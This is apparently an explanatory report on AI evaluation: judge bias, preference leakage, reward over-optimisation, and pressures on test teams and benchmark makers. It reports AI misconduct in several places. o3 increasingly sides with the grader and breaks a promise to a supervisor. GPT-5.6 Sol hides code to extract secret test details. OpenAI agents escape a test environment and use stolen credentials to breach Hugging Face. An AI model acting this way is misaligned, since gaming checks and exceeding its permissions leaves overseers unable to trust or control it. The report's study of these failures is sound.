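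Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) proposed a different explanation for why judges vote for their own wrong answers in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. A judge that can't solve a problem may not know which answer is right, and may vote for a wrong one whoever wrote it. To test this, they took questions that the judge had got wrong and another model had got right. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with a third model's wrong answer and measured how likely the judge was to vote for the replacement. They counted as self-preference only the amount by which the judge was more likely to vote for its own wrong answers than for the replacements.

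Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured in the earlier way. On factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 points more than for other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 62% of the time, 19 points more than for other models'. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary experiments by Panickssery's team, the effect reversed, and GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own weaker summary than for another model's. About half of all their experiments still showed statistically significant self-preference. The study used mostly older models, and on open-ended tasks other AI models decided which answer was better.

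Yang and colleagues tried to compare only replies of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored replies from 20 other models, and the researchers treated two replies as equal if their scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Each model then chose between its own reply and an equal one, shown in both orders. A choice counted only if the model made it both times. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own reply 74% of the time. It chose a given reply 43% of the time when comparing equal replies from two other models, so its self-preference score was 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own reply 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%, a score of −0.23. Eight models significantly favoured their own replies, and nine significantly favoured other models' replies.

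This framework avoids the problem of questions the judge can't solve, but it has two weaknesses. First, AI judges decided which replies were equal, and if they overrated Claude's replies, Claude would wrongly appear to underrate itself. Human experts agreed with their equal-or-unequal verdicts on 79.8% of difficult pairs. Second, the baseline counts each of the two outside replies in turn as the target, so it can't exceed 50% and mostly reflects the judge's consistency. It can't remove the effect of a judge's preference for a style it also happens to write in.

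Some models do favour their own replies, but the early figures were far too high, and other models are biased against their own. A judge's own model gains in a ranking whether the judge recognises its own text or just shares its taste. Using a judge from an unrelated model family should help in both cases. A judge that can't solve the question needs a reference answer. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 solve maths problems before seeing the chatbots' answers, then use its solutions as a reference, it accepted wrong answers in 3 of 20 cases instead of 14. To reduce self-preference in general, Yang and colleagues had judges compare replies on five separate qualities and take the majority, which reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

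### Correcting a judge's score

If a developer knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the overall score. Suppose 60% of a new chatbot's replies are valid, and the judge accepts 96% of valid replies and catches 25% of invalid ones, much like the judges in Singapore. It wrongly passes the other 75% of the invalid replies, so its pass rate is

0.60 × 0.96 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.876

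The chatbot appears to be right about 88% of the time. Progress is also hard to see, because increasing the share of valid answers from 60% to 70% would raise the pass rate only to about 90%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978:

true share = (pass rate + share of invalid caught − 1) / (share of valid accepted + share of invalid caught − 1)

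To find the judge's error rates, the developer has people label 400 replies from earlier chatbots, and 200 turn out to be valid and 200 invalid. The judge accepts 192 of the valid replies and catches 50 of the invalid ones. Then

(0.876 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.126 / 0.21 = 0.60

This recovers the right answer, but dividing by 0.21 also makes any error in the numerator nearly five times larger. If the judge had happened to catch 60 of the 200 invalid replies, the estimate would have been 68%. Even with 10,000 judged replies from the new chatbot, the 95% confidence interval is about 14 percentage points either way. If the developer ignored the judge and had people label 400 random replies from the new chatbot, the interval would be about 5 points either way. The corrected score would need more than 3,000 human labels to be as precise.

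Lee and colleagues derive a condition that a judge must meet before the correction can beat using the same labels directly. A judge that is equally good at accepting valid replies and catching invalid ones must be right at least 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous chatbots, but even the small GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

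The correction is most useful when the developer can reuse old labels for each new model. Jain and colleagues did this with a more elaborate version, which used labelled feedback from five models to estimate all 14 judges' error rates together. It estimated the share of a model's feedback that was valid to within 1.2 percentage points.

Reusing labels assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the new model's replies. Training can make wrong answers more convincing, as Wen and colleagues showed with human evaluators. If the judge in the example caught only 15% of the new chatbot's invalid replies, the formula would give a valid share of 79% instead of 60%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises researchers to justify any shared calibration and to report how much the judge's reliability differs between the models they compare.

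### Is agreement with people the right test?

The correction also treats human labels as the truth. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, object to this using measurement theory from the social sciences. A measure is reliable if it gives the same result each time, and valid if it measures what it is meant to. Researchers have mostly defended AI judges by showing that their scores correlate with human scores, but this is weak evidence if the human scores are invalid.

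A high correlation between an AI judge's scores and human ratings is hard to interpret if the judge and the people had different instructions. Chehbouni and colleagues give the example of SummEval, a widely used set of human ratings of summaries. Its annotators rated fluency by whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical, comparing five summaries at a time on a scale of 1 to 5. Three later papers had AI judges score fluency on SummEval, but only one used that definition. Another gave no definition, and the third wrote its own and used a three-point scale. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that AI judges mix up separate qualities, such as fluency and relevance, even when their instructions define them.

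Combining several people's ratings into one label creates a similar problem. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) propose grouping items by how much the human raters agreed. Within each group, they compare how often the AI judge matches the majority with how often a person whose rating was left out of that majority does. A judge that matches the majority 60% of the time is doing badly if the person matches it 90% of the time, but quite well if the person also matches it 60% of the time. AI judges can also disagree with each other because a case is ambiguous. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), pairs of leading models disagreed on 10% to 22% of 300 conversations, mostly ambiguous ones.

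These are good reasons to distrust an agreement score, but they apply to human raters too. The strongest defence of AI judges is that they replace the raters companies actually hire, who often have a few minutes per task and no expertise in the subject. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers noticed the fewest errors in the replies that had the most errors. Chehbouni and colleagues themselves quote a paper by Gilardi and colleagues, who found in 2023 that ChatGPT might already be better than crowd workers at labelling text. On subjective tasks, *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that well-prompted judges agree with people at least as often as people agree with one another.

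An AI judge that is right 96% of the time on JudgeBench is very likely better than a hurried human generalist at judging questions with a definite answer. The size of the advantage is unknown, because none of these studies gave the best judges of 2026 and professional raters the same hard questions under a realistic time limit. The evidence that AI judges are better is weaker for tone, tact and contested opinions, where agreement with people is almost the only evidence available.

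Errors are also easier to find in AI judges than in human raters. A developer can swap the order of the replies in 10,000 pairs and check overnight whether the AI judge's choices change, whereas a human rater who sees a pair again may remember it. But the varied tastes of a team of human raters partly cancel out, while a single AI judge that prefers bullet points applies that preference to every reply it marks.

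## What happens when models train and grade one another?

A judge model's preference for bullet points does more harm when its judgments are also used to train the next model. This can create a loop in which one model writes training data or ratings, a new model learns from them, and a model related to the first grades the result.

### Training on AI feedback

Anthropic introduced an early version of the first two steps in 2022 with Constitutional AI, named after its "constitution", a short list of written principles. A chatbot answered harmful requests, then used one of the principles to criticise and rewrite its answers. The developers trained it to imitate the rewritten answers. A model then chose which of two new answers better followed a principle. These choices replaced human comparisons of harmlessness, though people still compared answers for helpfulness.

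Training on AI output is now routine. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls AI-written data a cornerstone of model training. But most developers don't disclose what they train on, so outsiders can't tell what share of a leading model's training data or ratings came from AI.

*SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop in LinkedIn's search engine. An AI judge scores search results from 0 to 4 under a written policy. Smaller models copy the judge at 1/92 of the cost, so LinkedIn can afford more than ten million scores a day. It uses these models to help train its search system, choose between new versions and monitor the live service. If the judge misreads the policy, the search system can learn the mistake and the monitoring will probably miss it.

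### Preference leakage

Li and colleagues tested whether AI judges favour models trained on their own output or on a related model's. In their main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained three copies of a small model, one on each set of answers. The large models then compared these student models' answers to 1,305 questions from two benchmarks.

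The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds the average of the win rates that the two teachers give it. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a 62% win rate against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives the same student 38%. The average is 50%, and 62% is 24% higher than that, so the score is 24%. With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, the measured score was 23.6% for students based on Mistral 7B and 27.9% for those based on Qwen 2.5 14B.

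With GPT-4o and Llama as teachers, the score was close to zero, possibly because the two models have similar preferences. The score only compares judges with each other, so it can't detect preferences they share.

The team then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using GPT-4o, Gemini and the Mistral students:

| Relation of the judge to the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
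|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers; same prompts | 19.3% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers; new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

In this set-up, the leakage score also fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the student learned from the teacher's preference comparisons instead of imitating its answers.

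Preference leakage is hard to detect because a judge can favour its students without recognising them. When Li and colleagues asked judges to identify their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as random guessing. A small program trained for this task correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the answers did contain traces of the students' teachers. Mixing in data from other sources weakened the leakage roughly in proportion, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

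Public rankings provide much less evidence. Three Vicuna models, which had learned from the output of OpenAI's models, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 was the judge, than on LMArena, where people vote. Three models are too few to show how much leakage distorts rankings in general.

### How a bias could build up

The loop can repeat with every new generation of models. Nobody seems to have measured what happens to a bias over many rounds, but a toy model with made-up numbers gives some idea. Let the bias be the number of extra points a judge gives to its own family's style. Each new model inherits 90% of the old bias, and each round of training adds another 0.1 points:

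bias next round = 0.9 × bias now + 0.1

Starting from zero, the bias is 0.1 after one round, 0.19 after two and 0.65 after ten. It settles at 1.0, where each round removes as much bias as it adds.

Suppose the developer adds unbiased human judgements every round, and these cut the inherited share by 30%, from 0.9 to 0.63. The bias settles at 0.1 / (1 − 0.63), or about 0.27. The 30% cut removes 73% of the final bias because it applies again in every round. Cutting the newly added bias by 30% instead would only lower the final level to 0.7.

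The benefit of human judgements depends on how much bias models inherit. If models kept only half of it, the bias would settle at 0.2 without human judgements and 0.15 with them. The benefit also depends on how biased the people are. If human judgements replaced 30% of the inherited share but carried the same bias at a level of 0.5, the bias would settle at about 0.64.

In the closest real measurement, shown in the table above, the leakage score was 82% to 94% of its original size when the judge's preferences reached the student through an intermediate model. That makes 0.9 a reasonable guess, but that guess is based on one extra step with one pair of judges.

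### When the score rises and quality falls

A developer can also make a model worse in a single round by training too hard against an imperfect score, which researchers call over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model to label pairs of replies instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, then optimised a chatbot's replies against each proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

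The simplest way to optimise is to generate n replies and keep the one the proxy scores highest. The gain in the gold score then followed this formula:

gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen replies have moved from what the chatbot would normally write. It is the square root of a statistical distance called the KL divergence, which for this method is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The proxy's strengths and flaws determine α and β. The gain peaks when d is α/2β. For illustration, let α be 1 and β be 0.25:

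| Replies to choose from | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With more replies to choose from, the developer is more likely to find one that benefits from the proxy's mistakes. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data on up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The drift penalty that OpenAI used for InstructGPT had the same effect here as stopping the training early, and didn't raise the gold score that the model could reach at a given distance. The team warned that this result might depend heavily on the experiment's settings.

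Newer models over-optimise too. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026), Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories using grades from another copy of the same model, while Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert. Claude's scores for the stories rose at first, then began to fall within a few hundred training steps. Even at their peak, the scores had improved only 8% as much as they did when Qwen3-8B was trained directly on Claude's scores.

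More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, reran the OpenAI set-up at MIT with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. In their theory, the safe KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling of the data allows the same small amount of extra optimisation.

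All three studies used a model in place of human judges. The studies are good evidence that over-optimisation happens, but they don't show how soon it would begin with human judges and the strongest models of 2026.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

A chatbot can exploit a judge's mistakes without detecting that there is a judge, because training reinforces whatever scores well. More capable models may also learn to work out what earns a high score from the grader, the automated process that scores them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, found that this tendency grew during the training of OpenAI's o3.

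A model that optimizes for the grader's approval usually behaves like one that optimizes for helping the user, because the grader mostly rewards helpful answers. To tell them apart, the researchers changed the model's beliefs by training one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, which said that the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. A second copy learned the reverse. If each copy wrote code in the style it believed the grader preferred, the model was following the grader. In other versions of the experiment, the grader's preferences conflicted with those of OpenAI's leadership or with a fictional EU law.

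The team did this at four stages of an o3 training run that included no safety training, using 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the model sided with the grader more often as training progressed. Its choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed comparatively little, so it wasn't just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

In another experiment, the documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the opposite. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed for the task. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

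| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model broke its promise about as often before it was given any documents as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. This suggests it already expected a reward for finishing.

The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, but results were mixed on the other two. The method may be biased towards the grader. When the researchers tested it on a model they had trained to please users, the method wrongly showed a slight preference for the grader on three of the four sets. They attribute this to weak training of that model. That is plausible, but the change during o3's training is still better evidence than the size of the preference at any one stage. Since the o3 versions had no safety training,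 the results don't show how the released model behaves.

If this tendency survives in finished models, it weakens the tests meant to catch it. A model that behaves well because it expects the grader to check can get the same score as one that would behave well anyway. Højmark and colleagues' *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account for OpenAI's blog, therefore recommends auditing models during training as well as after release.

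### Companies that measure themselves

AI companies also use their own models to measure their progress. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its* (2026). Ratings by Anthropic's own models produced this estimate for August and one of under 1% for February.

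Anthropic has a reasonable argument for publishing such figures. Its *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. But a Claude model that rates Claude's contribution may overrate or underrate it.

A constant error is unlikely to explain the rise. If the rating model had wrongly credited Claude with 5% of the work led by people, February's figure would have been about 5% even if Claude had led nothing. But the error could have grown as Claude's writing appeared in more of the work that people led. If Claude really led 15% of the work in August, wrongly crediting it with 13% of the rest would produce the published 26%. To check for this, people could rate a random sample of the August work without seeing the model's ratings.

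Anthropic plans to publish the figures regularly. It also plans to give embedded evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams so that they can monitor the figures, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has already assessed how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

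Outsiders sometimes use a company's own models to check their work about that company. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, wrote a note on Anthropic's output using the company's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled its researchers' output, assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. Claude, Anthropic's model, checked his mathematics, but no other person did. This is a fairly mild case because anyone can recheck a calculation.

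### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Choosing an unrelated judge is the remedy with the most direct evidence. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, leakage fell from about 24% when the judge had written the training data to 3% when the judge was a distantly related model. But a developer can't always tell which models are related, because their training data is secret. A judge from another company may also favor the same kinds of answers, as GPT-4o and Llama perhaps did.

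If a developer has to use a related judge, it can try to correct the bias. Li and colleagues tested several corrections on pairs of answers that people had already compared. The most effective one adjusted the judge's scores using a separate set of examples, and cut its excess errors in favour of related models from 17.8 to 7.3 points. Rewriting the answers to remove their style nearly halved leakage between GPT and Gemini in one experiment, but did not help in the test against human verdicts.

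Tasks with checkable answers leave less room for a judge's taste, and leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics. But a model can still game the check. Coding tasks often come with automatic tests, yet Højmark and colleagues found o3 increasingly siding with the grader on them. They also cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that hid code in its submissions to extract information about the secret tests. A developer therefore needs to keep the tests out of the model's reach and check how the model passed them.

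Keeping the judge fixed makes scores from different months comparable, though there seems to be no direct test of how much this helps. If Anthropic's rating model or its instructions changed between February and August, part of the rise could come from that change. Outside researchers can't always keep a judge fixed, because its owner may withdraw it. Li and colleagues had to switch to Gemini 2.0 for a later experiment when Gemini 1.5 was no longer available.

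A model trained against a fixed judge has more time to learn that judge's mistakes, so developers should regularly update the judge that provides rewards. They should use a separate, fixed judge to measure progress and keep its scores out of training.

Those updates need new judgements from a better source, ideally people. Ye and Benton tested this by repeatedly retraining the AI judge on new expert verdicts. For the short stories, retraining achieved about 80% of the possible improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert verdicts than training directly on the expert's scores. Rewriting the judge's rubric instead achieved at most 35%, with little improvement after the first update.

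For a second task, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for research experiments. The judge was also based on Haiku, while Claude Opus 4.5 gave the expert verdicts and measured the final result. Retraining the judge achieved the full improvement with a tenth of the expert verdicts. But all three models came from the same family, so a preference they shared would have counted as an improvement. The experiments support the idea of regular updates, but they don't show that human experts would agree with the results.

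Human labels used to check an AI judge also need protection from that judge's influence. LinkedIn checks its judge against a few hundred examples labelled by experts on its product team. When the judge disagreed with a label, staff examined its reasoning and changed the label if an expert agreed with the judge. In the first round of changes, Cohen's kappa between the judge and the labels rose from 0.67 to 0.71. Many of the corrections were probably right, since the judge often found details that people had missed in long documents. But part of the increase came from changing the labels to match the judge. The experts also reviewed only disagreements, so any mistake shared by the judge and the original labels would have remained.

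Experts would have to label a protected sample without seeing any AI verdict or asking a chatbot, which some paid raters do. The developer would have to keep the sample out of training and add new cases for each model. It could still correct mistakes in the sample if it kept the original labels and reported agreement with both versions.

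## What pressures act on company test teams and benchmark makers?

Keeping a test sample out of training takes time and can make a new model look worse. Inside an AI company, the test team usually has to insist on such precautions, while their employer wants to release the model. Benchmark makers don't work for the developer, but some depend on developers for money or early access to models.

### Where a company test team sits

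The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, described the usual internal process in August 2025. A test team first checks whether a model crosses a threshold of dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help to someone developing a biological weapon. If it does, the company adds safeguards, tests them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

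A company can fix the threshold in advance, but the final decision is still a judgement. According to the Forum, it depends partly on how people will use the model and on "the broader risk landscape". This gives executives wide discretion to approve a model that worries the test team.

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews test results and makes a recommendation. Executives then decide, overseen by a board committee that can halt a release. A bad result normally passes through colleagues and executives before it reaches a director. OpenAI has also twice changed the head of its Preparedness team, which tests for dangerous abilities, without a public announcement.

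The public learns of a bad result mostly when the company chooses to publish it. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and disclosed it only after independent researchers did.

Test staff at these companies usually receive part of their pay in shares. In 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements let it cancel the shares of departing staff who refused to promise not to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said his stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and it dropped the terms.

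Owning shares also affects people who stay at the company. Suppose a tester owns $2 million in shares, and reporting a serious fault would delay a release and cut the company's value by 1%, costing the tester $20,000. If the tester stays silent, and the faulty model has a 5% chance of causing an incident that cuts the company's value by 10%, the tester's average loss is $10,000. With these made-up numbers, the tester would lose $10,000 less on average by staying silent, and neither loss includes the harm to anyone outside the company.

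### Less time to test

Release dates have limited testing time for years. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had fitted its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had six months for GPT-4, but that some had less than a week for o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some dangerous abilities came to light only two months into testing.

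OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Automation is reasonable for known risks, because a program can run thousands of existing tests overnight, but it is poorly suited to finding new ones. For example, OpenAI's launch tests missed GPT-4o's sycophancy, while testers who talked to the model noticed that it was behaving oddly.

In 2026, two OpenAI employees warned executives by email that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation republished by The Straits Times. 杨 (2026) reports in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* ("OpenAI had staff warnings before its AI lost control, but executives ignored them,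 reports say") that, according to the two employees, no extra safeguards followed. Staff also told The New York Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, make most everyday decisions about security, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, isn't closely involved.

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a test environment. They had used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI wrote in its own report that it had seen models escaping during an evaluation in late May and had let the evaluation run, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

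OpenAI says it takes every safety report seriously and has slowed some of its development work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that in October the company replayed the incident with new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. A replay is easier than live monitoring because OpenAI already knew what to look for, but the result suggests that the two employees had been asking for something useful.

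### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff members. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

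OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct with several violations. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

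The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in separate posts on X. They explain each dismissal differently:

- In a post that Forlini quotes, Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while he worked on it.
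- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' written reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He says that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove the access, that it failed to do so, and that she reported herself within minutes of opening a sensitive message by accident.

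The dispute over METR therefore directly concerns only Korbak, although all three worry that OpenAI will use the dismissals to restrict outside evaluators. All three also deny leaking a story to The Information about a model design that would be harder to monitor. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) says they fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them.

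Twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives raised the case in a letter on 29 October. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Disappearing messages can hide a leak, but many people who work on security use them out of habit, and they also erase the record that could have settled the argument.

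OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company would have good reason to protect. The House letter asked OpenAI to explain what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them.

Both accounts could be partly right. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI enforces more strictly against people who cause it trouble. The best evidence would be how OpenAI has treated similar breaches by employees on other teams, and only OpenAI has those records.

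If test staff can't tell which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired, cautious ones will avoid permitted conversations too. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help even if all three dismissals were justified. So far, the evidence that colleagues have gone quiet comes from the researchers themselves.

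In 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team, for alleged leaking, according to Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a planning document on safety with three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI disputed parts of his account.

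### What whistleblower law covers

California, where OpenAI is based, protects employees who report wrongdoing to the government, to law enforcement or within their company. The lawyer Charlie Bullock explains in Nolan's article that the law doesn't generally protect those who go to the press or a private organisation. He knows of no law that would protect a disclosure to an outside AI safety group.

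A newer California law, SB 53, came into force in January 2026 and protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their company may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

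The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A tester who thinks a week was too short to test a model might struggle to show a risk of that scale. The section would almost certainly not cover a Project Lily reviewer, who rates style as a contractor.

European Union whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They protect people who report breaches to the authorities or, in limited cases such as an imminent danger to the public, disclose them publicly. Private evaluators have no special status there either.

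Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to private safety groups. A good argument for his view is that a company can't keep its security arrangements secret if every employee may choose whom to tell. But the people best able to judge a technical warning often work at such groups. To deal with part of the problem, a developer that invites an evaluator in could sign a contract that lists the subjects the developer's staff may discuss freely and promises not to punish them for doing so. If OpenAI and METR had signed such a contract, Korbak and his managers would have had far less to disagree about.

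### Who paid for FrontierMath?

Benchmark makers face a different pressure, because good test questions are expensive and AI developers can afford them. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days to solve. The leading models then solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%.

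That same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. The arrangement became widely known only in January 2025, after an Epoch AI contractor complained on the forum LessWrong.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, admitted that the organisation had made a mistake. He said its contract had prevented disclosure until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch AI explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and said it was preparing a set of 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

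Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But a developer can benefit from seeing a test without training on it, by trying several versions of a model and keeping the one that does best. The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. The lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI's access had inflated the earlier figure, because the set of problems had changed, OpenAI had probably used more computing power in its own test, and the released model differed from the December one.

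Held-back problems allow a better check. For a harder section of FrontierMath, OpenAI had access to 28 problems and Epoch AI kept back 20. Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20. A model that had memorised the answers would have solved a larger share of the 28. The two groups are small and may differ in difficulty, but this is decent evidence that memorisation didn't inflate the later score. Readers in December 2024 didn't know they needed such a check, and they had no way to make one.

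### The Leaderboard Illusion

Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, ranks models by users' votes, so there is no answer key to leak. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers could still gain an advantage, because LMArena let them test several unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the score they chose. The team counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

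Large developers also collected more of the users' prompts and votes, which they can train on. The team estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. To test how much this data helps, the team trained a small model on different mixtures. It won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, with no Arena data in the mixture and 49.9% with 70% Arena data.

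LMArena replied that private testing helps developers find the version that people like best, that any developer may submit models, and that one developer's decision to submit more of them isn't unfair to the rest. It also objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so a gain there says little about live votes from people. The second objection is sound, and it leaves the problem of selective publication untouched. (Several members of the team worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, but anyone can check their argument about selection.)

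Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 exposed this weakness. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard. The downloadable version later entered at 32nd. LMArena tightened its rules and said that Meta had misread its policy.

LMArena has since become a company that sells evaluation services to AI developers. Some of the firms it ranks are therefore its customers, and it could lose money if a ranking embarrasses one of them.

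### Why the best of ten scores too high

Suppose a developer privately tests ten versions that are all equally good, with a true score of 1,300. Each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. One version on its own has a 93.3% chance of scoring below 1,315. The chance that all ten do is

0.933¹⁰ = 0.50

So half the time, at least one version scores 15 points or more too high, and that is the one the developer publishes. The average overstatement is 1.54 standard deviations, or 15.4 points. It grows with the number of attempts:

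| Private versions tested | Average overstatement of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 points |
| 5 | 11.6 points |
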